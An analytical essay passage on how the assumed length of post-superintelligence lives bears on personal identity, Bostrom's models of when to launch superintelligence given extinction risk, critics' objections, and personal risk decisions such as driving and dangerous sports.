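Jeff McMahan offers a way to measure the loss without deciding how many people a long life contains. In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), he says that a person's *time-relative interest* in a future benefit depends on the size of the benefit and on how strongly the person is now psychologically connected to the one who will receive it. He uses this to explain why a newborn's death can be less bad for the newborn than a 20-year-old's death is for the 20-year-old, although the newborn loses more years. The newborn has hardly any psychological links to the adult it would have become. A 30-year-old may have similarly few links to the person who will have their name in ten thousand years.

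Suppose that connectedness halves every 100 years and that concern should track it. A year of life t years from now then counts for 2^(−t/100) of a present year. Added up over an endless life, this comes to

100 / ln 2 ≈ 144 years.

If connectedness halves every 100 years, an endless life is worth about as much present concern as 144 years in which connectedness doesn't fade. For a life with a constant annual hazard of death m, the equivalent number of years is 1/(m + d), where d is ln 2 divided by the number of years connectedness takes to halve.

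| Average remaining life | Halving every 25 years | Halving every 100 years | Halving every 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 19 | 31 | 39 |
| 60 years | 23 | 42 | 58 |
| 1,430 years | 35 | 131 | 718 |
| 1 million years | 36 | 144 | 1,441 |
| Endless | 36 | 144 | 1,443 |

On this view, it hardly matters to anyone alive now whether superintelligence would give people a thousand years or a billion. In the middle column, raising the average from 40 years to 1,430 multiplies a person's stake by about four, but raising it from 1,430 to a million adds only 10%.

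The result assumes that connectedness fades to zero at a steady rate. If 5% of a person's links never faded, perhaps because a basic temperament lasted, a million years would count for about 50,000. Memories also tend to fade quickly at first and more slowly later. If the weight after t years were 1/(1 + t/100), which also falls to one half after a century, a million years would count for about 920, and the total for an endless life would have no upper limit. Nobody has data on how connectedness fades over centuries, and it could well depend on how much people choose to record and reread.

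Many philosophers deny that people have less reason to care about a future self who is less psychologically connected to them. They argue that gradual change doesn't weaken this reason, particularly when it comes from learning and the person's own choices. A girl of ten will share few memories and opinions with herself at 60, yet we don't think her happiness at 60 counts for less when we decide how to protect her now. People also often hope to change, and someone who wants to become wiser would be disappointed to find they hadn't changed in 500 years.

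If concern halves every century, someone should care roughly 3% as much about being tortured in 500 years as about being tortured tomorrow. Most people would find that far too little. Williams himself made a similar point in 1970, when he argued that a man who learns he will be tortured tomorrow has every reason to be afraid, even if he also learns that someone will first erase his memories and replace his character.

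People want a future for more than one reason, and only some of those reasons depend on psychological links. A plan to finish a novel matters less to someone who will stop caring about the novel, but the wish to avoid agony or enjoy a summer morning seems to need no link of memory. So it is reasonable to give the distant future somewhat less weight as character changes. The figure of 144 years, however, is best treated as the extreme case. It also measures concern only from today. The person alive in the year 5000 would care just as much about their own next century, and someone who adds up the good in the whole life has no reason to discount any of it.

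### Copies and backups

The same theories give different verdicts on emulation, which at present would mean destroying the brain to scan it.

| What a person's survival requires | Scanning and emulation | Restoring last month's backup after a fatal accident | Two copies running at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same living body or brain | The person dies, and a replica begins | Another replica begins | Two replicas |
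| Psychological continuity without branching | The person survives | The person survives with a month missing, unless the lost month counts as a branch | The original person is neither copy |
| Lewis's connected stages | The person survives, for as long as connections last | The one who lived through the lost month dies, and another who shared his past goes on | Two people, who shared a past |
| Parfit's view that identity isn't what matters | What matters survives | Nearly all that matters survives | What matters survives twice over |

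*Against Coercion* (2026) says that the psychological view is a leading one but not universally accepted, and that the continuity must have the right kind of cause. Opponents of this view include Eric Olson, who holds that a person is a living animal. McMahan requires that enough of the same brain go on supporting consciousness, so on his view, too, scanning is fatal. The philosopher David Chalmers has argued that replacing a brain bit by bit while it keeps working would be a safer way to survive than a sudden scan.

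Two running copies of a person are a problem because identity is transitive. If both copies are Anna, they must be each other, but they are in different rooms, thinking different thoughts. Perry (1972) gives an early version of this problem, in which Brown, Jones and Smith go into hospital for "brain rejuvenation". A machine reads each patient's brain and builds a healthier duplicate. After an accident destroys two of the brains, a nurse covers it up by putting duplicates of the third into more than one body, and two men wake up with all of Jones's memories. One of them may be talking to the nurse while the other is with Jones's wife.

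One reply is that a person survives only if there is a single copy, but then Anna's survival could depend on a technician in another city, who would end her life by switching on a second copy she never heard of. Parfit concludes that identity can't be what matters. *Algorithmic Idealism II* (2025) summarises his example of a teletransporter, which destroys a traveller and builds a replica elsewhere. Strictly, the replica may be someone else, but the traveller has lost nothing worth caring about if the psychological connections remain.

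*All the World's a Stage* explains that Lewis identified psychological continuity with the relation between stages of one continuing person, so that both continuity and identity could be what matters. On his view, when someone is copied, two people existed all along and shared their stages until the copying. Parfit objected that if one of them died soon afterwards, it would be odd to say that the wish to survive they shared before the copying came true for the one who died. Backups would make such cases common. A man who saves a copy of himself on Monday and faces death on Wednesday may find little comfort in knowing that someone will wake up with his memories up to Monday.

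*Self-consciousness and personal identity in quantum panprotopsychism* (2025) tries to avoid the problem by arguing that exact copies are impossible, because quantum physics forbids duplicating an unknown quantum state. That argument helps only if a person's identity depends on the brain's exact quantum state. Emulation assumes that it doesn't, and few neuroscientists think it does.

Minds that began as AI already raise a version of this question, because one conversation may run on several machines. The philosopher Jonathan Birch compares this to a patient who sees a different doctor at each visit. Each doctor reads the previous one's notes but isn't the same person. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) replies that the comparison fails when both machines run the same model, since the second then has all of the first's dispositions as well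 as the transcript. It accepts that continuity may fail if the system passes the conversation to a model of a different size. A digital person would face the same danger if, after a thousand years of upgrades, someone restored their files on software that worked differently.

No experiment can settle these disputes, because the copy would claim to be the original either way, so a person would have to choose under uncertainty. Suppose that someone with a body that doesn't age can expect to live 1,430 years, and an emulation a million. If every year counts equally, emulation offers more expected years as long as the chance that the emulation would be the same person is above 0.14%. If concern for future years halves every century, the chance has to be above 91%.

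### Is seventy years enough?

Some people think it is pointless to ask about living for millions of years because a life is already complete at about seventy. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view. It holds that dying before then is bad, but living longer is not much better. He distinguishes it from the "fair innings" view in medical ethics, which is about who has had their share of life. If people normally lived to 500, a fair innings would presumably rise to 500, but on the full cup view, a life would still be complete at about seventy.

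Bostrom rejects the view because he thinks it confuses age with what usually accompanies it. Later years now often bring illness, loneliness and the loss of friends, so it isn't surprising if people want fewer of them. We can infer little from that about years spent in full health among people who also go on living. This seems right, so anyone who thinks the number seventy matters in itself needs to show why.

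He adds evidence from people already past seventy. In *Health values of hospitalized patients 80 years or older*, Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues (1998) asked 414 patients how much of a year in their current health they would give up to spend the rest in excellent health. Only 31% rated their quality of life as excellent or very good, yet 69% would give up at most one month. On average, patients valued a year in their current health as much as 9.7 months in excellent health. Relatives and others who spoke for the patients expected them to give up more, and patients who were still alive a year later would give up less than before. Tsevat told the Los Angeles Times (*Long Life Rates Over Health, Aged Say*) that people adapt to conditions they would once have thought unendurable.

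Other surveys are less favourable. Ayalon and King-Kallimanis (2010), in *Trading years for perfect health*, found that older Americans in a national sample valued ten years in imperfect health the same as 6.9 healthy years, so they would give up nearly a third of that time to be healthy. In *Health values of the seriously ill*, patients valued a year in their current health the same as about 8.8 healthy months on average, and half of them were likely to die within six months. *Preferences for health-related quality of life*, a systematic review, includes a Dutch study in which older people gave up fewer years than younger people and another in which age made no difference.

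Even the 1998 result shows only that most very old patients don't regard their remaining time as nearly worthless. It compares sick years with healthy ones, not a year at 85 with a year at 40. Preferences also varied greatly, and 6% of the patients would have given up almost the whole year for two healthy weeks or less. Wanting to go on living also doesn't disprove the cup view, since its defenders could attribute that wish to habit or fear.

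For very long lives, the view that later years are worth less makes much difference only if it is extreme. If each year after seventy were worth a hundredth of an earlier one, another 1,400 years would still be worth 14 ordinary years, and another million would be worth 10,000. A million-year life would be no better than an ordinary one only if the later years were worth nothing, or if their value shrank so fast that the total approached a ceiling.

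## How does the assumed lifespan affect when to build superintelligence?

Anyone who dies before superintelligence arrives will miss whatever long life it could have given them, but launching it before it is safe could kill everyone. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* weighs these dangers against each other. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with a fatal heart condition who is considering risky surgery, and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette. The patient may die in the operation but will die fairly soon without it, and a more skilful surgeon may become available later.

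The paper takes a *person-affecting* view, which here means counting only the interests of people who already exist. On this view, extinction is bad because eight billion people would die, and the loss of all later generations does not make it worse. Bostrom told a reader that he would not argue this view is correct. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated morality, and that it is worth working out what each part implies.

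In his models, the assumed lifespan strongly affects whether superintelligence is worth launching at all, but it has much less effect on the best launch date, at least for lifespans longer than a few centuries.

### Launch now or never

Suppose that the only options are to launch superintelligence today or never. Without it, people live another 40 years on average. With it, there is a probability x that everyone dies at once, and otherwise people live another L years on average. Launching raises life expectancy if (1 − x)L is more than 40, which means that

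x < 1 − 40/L.

If the assumed lifespan, L, is 60 years, the highest tolerable risk is 33%. At 1,400 years, Bostrom's main case, it is 97%, and at a million years it is above 99.99%.

He also allows for a difference in the quality of life, which has little effect on the tolerable risk when the assumed lifespan is very long. If life after a good launch were twice as good as life now, the tolerable risk would rise from 33% to 67% in the 60-year case, but only from 97.1% to 98.6% in the 1,400-year case.

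In these figures, a year of life in the distant future counts as much as a year now. A *pure time discount rate* makes a benefit count for less only because it comes later. At 3% a year, a year of life a century from now counts for about 5% of a present year, and one five centuries from now for less than a millionth. The discount rate adds to the yearly death rate, as fading concern for one's future self did in the previous section. At 3%, an average of 40 more years is worth 18 present years, and an average of 1,400 is worth about 33. The tolerable risk then falls from 97% to about 44%. Even an endless life is worth only slightly more than 33 present years, so it raises the tolerable risk to 45%.

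| Average years left after a good launch | Highest tolerable risk with no discounting | With 3% discounting | With 5% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 33% | 15% | 11% |
| 120 | 67% | 30% | 22% |
| 1,400 | 97% | 44% | 32% |
| 1 million | 99.996% | 45% | 33% |
| Endless | Anything below 100% | 45% | 33% |

With a discount rate of a few per cent, it therefore makes almost no difference whether people would live for a thousand years or forever. The discount rate matters far more, and a rate as high as 3% is hard to defend for a person's own life. It implies that a 20-year-old should care only 30% as much about being healthy at 60 as about being healthy now, even if they were certain to live that long. If concern for the future halves every century, the rate is about 0.7% a year. The tolerable risk is then 76% for a life of 1,400 years and 78% for an endless one.

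### How long to wait

In reality, developers could also launch later, after more safety research. Bostrom assumes that the risk of catastrophe starts at p0 and falls at a steady rate r, so that it is p0e^(−rt) after t years. People die at a rate m0 before the launch and m1 after a successful one. The expected remaining life of someone alive today is then

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0t))/m0 + e^(−m0t) × (1 − p0e^(−rt)) × 1/m1.

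The first term is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times the average life afterwards. The expected life is longest when the slope of this function is zero, which gives a best delay of

t* = (1/r) × ln[p0(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. Under the formula, the best time to launch superintelligence is once its risk has fallen to (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r), however high that risk was at the start.

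For example, suppose the risk is 20% today and safety research cuts it by a fifth each year, so that r is about 0.223. With Bostrom's m0 of 2.5% a year and a life of 1,400 years after launch, it is best to launch when the risk has fallen to 9.8%, which takes 3.2 years. After that, waiting would lose more life than it saves, because another year would cut the risk by roughly two percentage points, while about 2.5% of people would die before the launch.

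The next table applies the formula to other cases.

| Risk today | Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay if people then live 60 years | If 1,400 years | If a billion years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 1.8 years | None | None |
| 20% | 20% | 8.0 years | 3.2 years | 3.1 years |
| 20% | 50% | 4.1 years | 2.6 years | 2.5 years |
| 50% | 10% | 19.5 years | 9.4 years | 9.1 years |
| 50% | 1% | 74 years | None | None |
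| 80% | 1% | 121 years | 14 years | 11 years |

Very slow safety progress can favour an immediate launch, because waiting does little to reduce the risk. Very fast progress also keeps the delay short, because the risk soon becomes low. Delays are longest between these extremes, when the risk starts high and research reduces it slowly but steadily.

In the table, raising the assumed lifespan from 1,400 years to a billion shortens the delay in the 20% example by about seven weeks. A commenter on the paper said that 1,400 years seemed arbitrary, and wrongly claimed that assuming a million or a billion years would have produced "launch immediately" for all but extreme settings. The effect is small because someone who dies while waiting and someone who dies in a failed launch lose the same long life, so lengthening that life increases both losses equally. Lifespan matters in the 60-year case because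 each year lived before the launch is then a substantial part of the life at stake.

The objection does hold for the launch-or-never model without discounting, where the tolerable risk approaches 100%. In his reply, Bostrom agreed that he had chosen 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy could rise even at high levels of AI risk. He added that launching at once is not almost always the best choice in his fuller models, even if people would live for a billion years afterwards. The same is true of his simplest timing model.

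### How many people would die while waiting?

The death rate before launch affects the best launch date more than whether people would live a thousand years or a billion afterwards. The model turns a life expectancy of 40 years into a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which would mean 200 million deaths a year among eight billion people. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of the population. Most people alive today will not die for decades, so far fewer would die during a short delay than in the model. With realistic death rates, which would rise as the existing population aged, the best delay in the 20% example would be roughly seven or eight years instead of three.

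The best launch date would also vary greatly with age. Given the death rates of American men used earlier and 1,400 years of life after a good launch, the best date would be about 11 years away for a 40-year-old, less than three years away for a 70-year-old, and about three months away for an 80-year-old.

Bostrom discusses this conflict at length, although his main calculations use a single death rate for everyone. He expects people who are old, sick, poor or unhappy to gain from an earlier launch, since they have less to lose or less time left. A society that gave extra weight to the worst-off would therefore launch sooner. Concern for relatives may not change this much, because young people who would hurry for their grandparents' sake offset old people who would wait for their grandchildren's.

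### When extra years are worth less

Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. This suggests that people value the next 40 years more than the 40 after that. Bostrom represents this with a utility function, which converts an amount of life x into its value to the person:

u(x) = x^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ).

Here γ is the curvature. If it is zero, a life twice as long is worth twice as much. Studies in health economics suggest values between about 0.15 and 0.35, and Bostrom uses 0.26 for his main results. At 0.26, a guaranteed life of 1,400 years is worth about 14 times as much as one of 40 years, instead of 35 times. In the launch-or-never model without discounting, this reduces the tolerable risk from 97% to 93%.

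His fuller model combines this curvature with a 3% discount rate and assumes that life after a good launch is twice as good as life now. These are some of its results.

| Risk today | Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay with no curvature | With curvature of 0.26 | With curvature of 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | None | 1.1 years | 1.9 years |
| 50% | 1% | None | 4.4 years | 7.1 years |
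| 50% | 10% | 6.7 years | 8.4 years | 9.0 years |
| 80% | 1% | 27.1 years | 31.7 years | 33.0 years |
| 80% | 50% | 3.9 years | 4.2 years | 4.4 years |

Curvature lengthens the best delay in every row, but usually by no more than a few years. However, a curvature of 0.26 represents only mild caution. Someone with that curvature would accept a 40% chance of immediate death in return for a 60% chance of doubling their remaining life. Many people would refuse that bet, and their best delay would be longer than the table shows. The "full cup" view, on which years after seventy add little, is more extreme, and Bostrom accepts that it would lengthen the best delay significantly.

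A higher discount rate can lengthen or shorten the best delay. It favours waiting if life after the launch is no better than life now, because the distant years at stake count for less, but it favours launching sooner if life would be much better, because the improvement would come earlier. With a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year and no curvature, the best delay is 7.7 years at a discount rate of 1.5%, 6.7 years at 3% and 5.7 years at 5%.

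### A pause once AGI exists

The models so far assume that superintelligence could be launched at any time and that safety improves steadily. Bostrom thinks a pause would be most useful after developers have built an AGI system but before they deploy it widely. Until the system is built, researchers have to work on weaker ones and guess which findings will carry over. Once it exists, they can test it directly and use it to help with the research. He expects very rapid safety progress for some weeks or months, fast progress for about a year, and then diminishing returns.

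Suppose the risk falls from 20% to 12% in the first three months, then to 8% over the following year, and then by a tenth each year. During the first 15 months, each month of waiting prevents more expected deaths than it allows. After that, another year of waiting would reduce the risk by only 0.8 percentage points, while 2.5% of people would die at the model's death rate. The best pause is therefore about 15 months. In Bostrom's own versions, the best pause is often between a few months and a few years.

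He also considers what to do if nobody knows how dangerous the system is. In this model, its initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1% and 99%. Developers test the system each time safety work has cut the risk by a fifth, and its chance of failing the test equals its current risk. By the first test, the average estimate of the risk has dropped from 50% to 40%. A pass lowers it further to 24%, and a failure raises it to 64%. The best plan is then to decide when to launch based on the test results instead of fixing a date in advance. Developers who follow it usually launch within a year or two if the system was fairly safe to begin with, and wait longer if it was dangerous.

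Bostrom sums up his approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build AGI quickly but be prepared to slow down before deploying it. In some of his scenarios, it is best to speed up development because the most productive safety research can only start once AGI exists. The benefit of speeding up depends on developers pausing before deployment. In the example with a 20% risk that falls by a fifth each year, launching today would give people 1,120 years on average. If AGI arrived five years later and developers launched it without a pause, the average would be about 1,160 years. Speeding up could therefore make people worse off if competition prevented the pause.

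He states that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". Nobody controls the launch date, and attempts to delay it could backfire. A pause might come too early and discredit later ones, or move the work to military projects and less cautious countries. Computing hardware could keep improving during the pause, so that AI would advance suddenly afterward. A temporary ban could also become permanent. He finds it more attractive for the leading developer to use up its lead on safety work, because such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he adds that the leaders are now only a few months apart, which would leave little time for that work.

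### If ageing could be cured first

Waiting is harmful in these models because people keep dying of old age. If medicine stopped ageing without superintelligence, a long delay would do very little harm. Bostrom gives the example of becoming confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years for superintelligence would then carry about the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years does now. In the example with a 20% risk that falls by a fifth each year, cutting the model's death rate by 90% lengthens the best delay from 3.2 years to 14.5.

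Several commenters complained that Bostrom shows what such a breakthrough would change but does not estimate how likely it is. This gap is serious because even a moderate chance of a cure weakens the case for taking large risks. Suppose that, without superintelligence, there is a 30% chance that a treatment giving people 1,400 more years arrives in 30 years. At the model's death rate, 47% of people would live long enough to receive it. Average remaining life without superintelligence would be about 230 years instead of 40, and the tolerable risk in the launch-or-never model would fall from 97% to 83%. If the treatment were certain to arrive, the tolerable risk would be 51%.

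Bostrom replied that better longevity medicine would be a good way to make waiting less harmful, but that progress had been slow. His caution about longevity medicine fits the evidence from earlier sections. AI short of superintelligence might speed up progress, which he sees as another reason for any pause to come late. He also pointed out that civilisation could collapse during a long wait.

Preserving the brains of people who die could also make waiting less harmful, if a superintelligence could later revive them. If this worked for half of those who died before the launch, the best delay in the 20% example would roughly double, to about six years. Bostrom thinks there is a reasonable chance that current preservation methods are good enough. But almost nobody uses them, and he considers the social obstacles formidable.

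### Should anyone accept the gamble?

Bostrom notes that the probability of universal death in his models can also be read as the expected share of humanity that dies. A commenter used this to describe an equivalent case, in which launching superintelligence would certainly kill 97% of people and give the other 3% another 1,400 years. Average remaining life would be 42 years, slightly more than the 40 years without a launch, so launching is the better choice under the launch-or-never model. Most people would find this monstrous. The commenter added that a 97% chance of killing everyone is arguably worse, because the surviving 3% could have descendants.

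Bostrom answered that the model shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, and that this doesn't make a 97% risk acceptable. He also suggested that killing people in a lottery may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers are the same. People who care about equality might also object to the deal because the survivors would get so much more life than everyone else.

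This answers the objection to the 97% figure, but in the later models the best launch date can also carry a large risk. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the timing formula gives a best launch date about nine years away, when the chance that everyone will die is still 32%. Average remaining life would be about 770 years, so launching then is a good bet for each person if only length of life matters. Many people would still want a lower risk.

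Another commenter pointed out that the calculations always give the longer life to everyone. If only one person in ten received it and the others lived their usual 40 years, the average after a good launch would be 176 years. The tolerable risk based on that average would be 77%, but nine people in ten would be risking their lives without gaining any extra years. If everyone knew in advance who would get the longer life, the others would have good reason to oppose any risk at all. The models also assume that life after a successful launch is worth living, so they leave out the very long bad lives discussed in the section on lock-in.

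The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is more hostile to the whole approach in *Full speed ahead!*. He accepts that an aligned superintelligence could probably extend lives radically, but he thinks Bostrom ignores what people want, including their wish for humanity to continue. He expects that most ordinary people would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000, and would think it was crazy to ask. He has no survey to support this, and some people would certainly accept a higher risk.

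Häggström's point about consent is stronger. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent at all. Bostrom told a different reader that an analysis can inform a decision regardless of who should make it, just as a patient can study the odds before choosing surgery. But a patient chooses only for himself. The 80-year-old who wants superintelligence in three months would be imposing the risk on the 40-year-old who would rather wait 11 years, so showing that a gamble is good on average does not give anyone the right to take it.

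Häggström also calls the policy disclaimer a "motte-and-bailey" tactic, which means making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. He fears that policymakers will remember the call for speed and forget the assumptions. Bostrom states the person-affecting assumption clearly, even in the paper's subtitle, but the surgery comparison and the advice to be "swift to harbor" are easy to read as recommendations.

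### Growth instead of longer lives

The economist Charles Jones studies a related choice in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). As Bostrom summarises it, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra income falls as people get richer.

For example, suppose the AI makes incomes grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and people value a year of life at six times what they spend in a year. This multiple rises as they get richer, because extra spending matters less and staying alive matters more. The planner should stop the AI when the multiple reaches ten, because the expected loss from a 1% risk of extinction then equals the gain from 10% more income.

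If every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, the planner should stop after 40 years, when incomes would be 55 times higher and the total risk of extinction would be 33%. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, the planner should stop after about four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%. On this second assumption, even infinite wealth would not justify a one-off risk above 14%.

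The prospect of longer lives can justify accepting more risk, because people who value extra income very little may still want to stay alive. In Bostrom's launch-or-never model without discounting, doubling remaining life from 40 to 80 years would justify an extinction risk of up to 50%. Jones likewise finds that the tolerable risk rises greatly if AI also reduces mortality. The case for accepting a large risk of extinction therefore depends much more on medical advances than on economic growth.

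### Counting future generations

An *impersonal* view also counts people who may or may not come to exist. Bostrom took this view in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), where he showed that even very long delays in developing technology can be worthwhile if they reduce existential risk. If a good future would last a billion years, postponing it by ten million years would lose 1% of it, the same expected loss as from one percentage point of extinction risk.

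On this view, the deaths of individuals during a delay matter much less than the chance that civilisation ends before superintelligence arrives. Bostrom cites a 2021 model by D. Binder that balances this danger against the risk of the launch. If civilisation has a chance h of ending each year and nearly all the value of the future lies after a successful launch, the best time to launch is when the launch risk has fallen to h/(h + r), which does not depend on how long individuals live.

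Excluding the risk from AI, Ord's estimates imply that h is about 0.07% a year. In the 20% example where the risk falls by a fifth each year, the best delay is then about 18 years, compared with three on the person-affecting view. If the risk fell by only 1% a year, the best delay would be 108 years, compared with no delay on the person-affecting view. The best launch date therefore depends much more on the choice between these moral views than on whether people would live for a thousand years or a billion.

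Matthew Barnett, who favours faster AI development, rejects the impersonal view. In a comment on Bostrom's paper, he argued that a pause would cause grave harm to billions of living people by delaying medical progress. He said that there could be more than 10^23 people in the future, so under a theory that gives each of them significant weight, everyone alive today would barely count. He would reject such a theory even if AI were more dangerous than he believes, though he admits that his case for speed depends largely on the risk being low. Others replied that slower development might also be better for people alive today, because fast progress could cause mass unemployment or concentrate power.

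Barnett is right that the impersonal view can require extreme sacrifices from the living, but many people care about future generations without counting every possible person equally. One commenter estimated the effect of such concern by supposing that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for all later generations. In the 20% example, people could then wait about 11 years to launch instead of three. Their average remaining life would fall from about 1,170 years to 1,050, and the risk of extinction at launch would fall from 10% to less than 2%.

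## How does the assumed lifespan affect personal choices?

Few people can influence when superintelligence arrives, but everyone decides how much risk to take before then. Someone who might live for thousands of years if the launch of superintelligence goes well has far more to lose in a car crash than someone who will die at 80 regardless. The difference depends on how long that life would be and how likely the person is to reach it.

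### The chance of living to see the end of ageing

A pseudonymous forum post from 2023, *My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk*, estimates this chance with a simple model. Its author, who was born in 2001 and lives in the US, combined US death rates with a Metaculus forecast that had a median AGI date of 2034. In the model, AGI either kills everyone or doesn't, and survival is more likely the later it arrives. If people survive, they have an 80% chance of eventually solving ageing, which takes five years on average. Simulating many futures gave these results for the author.

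| Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|
| Dies before AGI | 10% |
| Dies from AGI | 35% |
| Survives AGI, but nobody ever solves ageing | 11% |
| Survives AGI, but dies before anyone solves ageing | 1% |
| Lives to see the end of ageing | 43% |

These figures are based on the author's guesses. The author chose the 80% "without much thinking about it" and describes the assumed risk from AI as relatively pessimistic. In a second version, the median date for AGI moves to 2056 and the risk falls from 15% in 2023 to 1% by 2060. The chance of dying from AGI then drops to between 1% and 4% for most people, and the most likely outcomes are dying before AGI and living to see the end of ageing.

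Forecasts of AGI still differ widely. Some researchers expect it within a few years. In July 2026, Metaculus's list of questions on AGI showed a forecast of October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median of 2050 among experts, using a demanding definition and assuming that AGI arrives this century.

The next table shows how the date of AGI changes a person's chance of seeing the end of ageing. It uses the 80% from the 2023 post, the post's 39% chance that AGI kills those who live to see it (35 out of 90), and the earlier death rates for American men. It assumes treatments arrive exactly five years after AGI.

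| Age in 2026 | AGI in 2028 | AGI in 2032 | AGI in 2050 | AGI in 2080 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 49% | 48% | 46% | 21% |
| 45 | 48% | 47% | 35% | Under 1% |
| 65 | 43% | 38% | 8% | Almost none |

For a 25-year-old, it hardly matters whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2050, but a 65-year-old will probably miss the treatments if AGI takes until 2050. The table probably understates the chances for later dates, because it assumes the danger from AI stays constant. If the danger fell as in the post's second version, the 25-year-old's chance would be just over 70% whether AGI arrived in 2032 or 2050.

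A commenter called the five-year wait for treatments "an extremely wild claim", because experiments on ageing require people to age. If treatments took 30 years after AGI in 2032, the chance would fall to 44% for the 25-year-old, 26% for the 45-year-old and less than 2% for the 65-year-old.

Living to see the end of ageing also doesn't guarantee a very long life. The post gives someone born in 1990 a 24% chance of living past 1,000, which is a 40% chance of having the option multiplied by a 60% chance of wanting it. This assumes that almost everyone who passes 100 in this way also reaches 1,000. At Bostrom's death rate of 0.07% a year, only about 53% of them would, which would lower the 24% to about 13%. The risk that civilisation fails would lower it further.

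### What a one-in-a-million risk costs

A *micromort* is a one-in-a-million chance of death. It shortens a person's expected remaining life by a millionth, which is 21 minutes for someone who expects to live another 40 years.

The table compares this with longer assumed lifespans. The last column uses the US rate that Zerner gives in *How much should we value life?*, about one death per 100 million vehicle miles, or a hundredth of a micromort per mile. That rate includes deaths of pedestrians and people in other cars, so it overstates the driver's own risk.

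| What the person might live for | Expected years | Cost of one micromort | Cost of driving a mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary life | 40 | 21 minutes | 13 seconds |
| A 43% chance of 1,400 years | 600 | 5 hours | 3 minutes |
| A 10% chance of 100,000 years | 10,000 | 3.7 days | 53 minutes |
| A 10% chance of a billion years | 100 million | 100 years | 1 year |
| The same 10% chance, discounted at 3% a year | 3.3 | Under 2 minutes | 1 second |

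Someone who has 10,000 expected years of life and drives 10,000 miles a year loses a year of expected life for every year of driving. If they have a 10% chance of living a billion years, they lose 10,000 expected years for every year of driving. As in the previous section, a 3% discount rate reduces an endless life to about 33 present years and an ordinary one to 18. At that rate, the expected loss from a micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of death, is nearly ten minutes for an ordinary life, and the 10% chance of a billion years adds less than two minutes.

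A very long life can account for most of a person's expected future years even if it is unlikely. In *Prudential Longtermism*, Gustafsson and Kosonen start from the 0.13% yearly death rate of Americans aged 30 to 31. At that rate, a person who stopped ageing would live another 770 years on average, compared with the 50 they can expect now. If a treatment to stop ageing has more than an 8% chance of working for that person, most of their expected life lies more than a century away. Gustafsson and Kosonen conclude that avoiding an early death is "all the more pressing".

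Gustafsson and Kosonen also consider whether the distant future could matter 10,000 times as much to a person as the next century. That would require an average lifespan of about a million years, which stopping ageing alone could not provide. They think uploading could make the distant future matter that much, if the person has reason to care about each of a huge number of copies.

### Driving and dangerous sports

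Zerner converts the risks into dollars. He multiplies his revised expectation of 24,000 years by $500,000 a year to get $12 billion for a life, and settles on $10 billion after allowing for the chance that brain preservation works. At that value, the risk of driving a mile costs $10, or $2.50 for a sober, careful driver, who he supposes runs a quarter of the average risk. In 2021, he used the same method to calculate that the risk of COVID-19 from eating indoors at a restaurant would cost him $400. He decided against indoor meals and thought driving was worthwhile only for trips that mattered.

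One commenter objected that the price he puts on his life depends heavily on his wealth. He might pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of dying, but he couldn't pay the same to avoid a 0.01% chance even if his life became a hundred times longer, because a few such payments would bankrupt him.

The commenter is right about the dollar figures, because a longer future doesn't give anyone more money today. It may justify spending a larger share of a fixed budget on safety, but the best purchases are still those that reduce risk the most per dollar. An alternative to driving also has to be safer to be worth paying for on these grounds. Zerner remarks that $2.50 a mile is about the price of an Uber, but an Uber passenger can still die in a crash.

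Comparing the years gained with the enjoyment lost avoids the problem of wealth. External causes such as accidents and violence kill roughly 0.05% of young adults a year. Suppose someone could halve that risk by living very cautiously for the ten years until AGI arrives. Their chance of dying would fall by 0.25 percentage points. With 600 expected years at stake, they would gain 1.5 years, so the caution would be worthwhile if it took away less than 15% of the value of those ten years. With 10,000 expected years, they would gain 25 years, and the caution would be worthwhile even if it took away all enjoyment for the decade. In practice, a decade indoors could also damage their health.

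Dangerous sports are easier to give up than travel. Suppose a parachute jump carries a five-in-a-million chance of death. On average, it would take less than two hours from an ordinary life, about a day from someone with 600 expected years, and 18 days from someone with 10,000. Many people would give up two hours for a jump, but few would give up 18 days. Someone who expects a very long life could also wait a century to take up parachuting, when it may be much safer. *finm's shortform* describes a hypothetical person who learns that they have stopped ageing. Accidents would then be the main threat to their life, and they would have good reason to try harder to avoid them.

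### Health and brain preservation

The forum post *Prudential implications of the Most Important Century hypothesis* ranks sudden deaths, such as those from car crashes, as the most important for a young person to avoid. It suggests that healthier eating may matter less, because in 30 years someone dying slowly could perhaps have their brain preserved in time, but that a healthy lifestyle might still be very valuable if it prevents sudden deaths from causes such as heart attacks.

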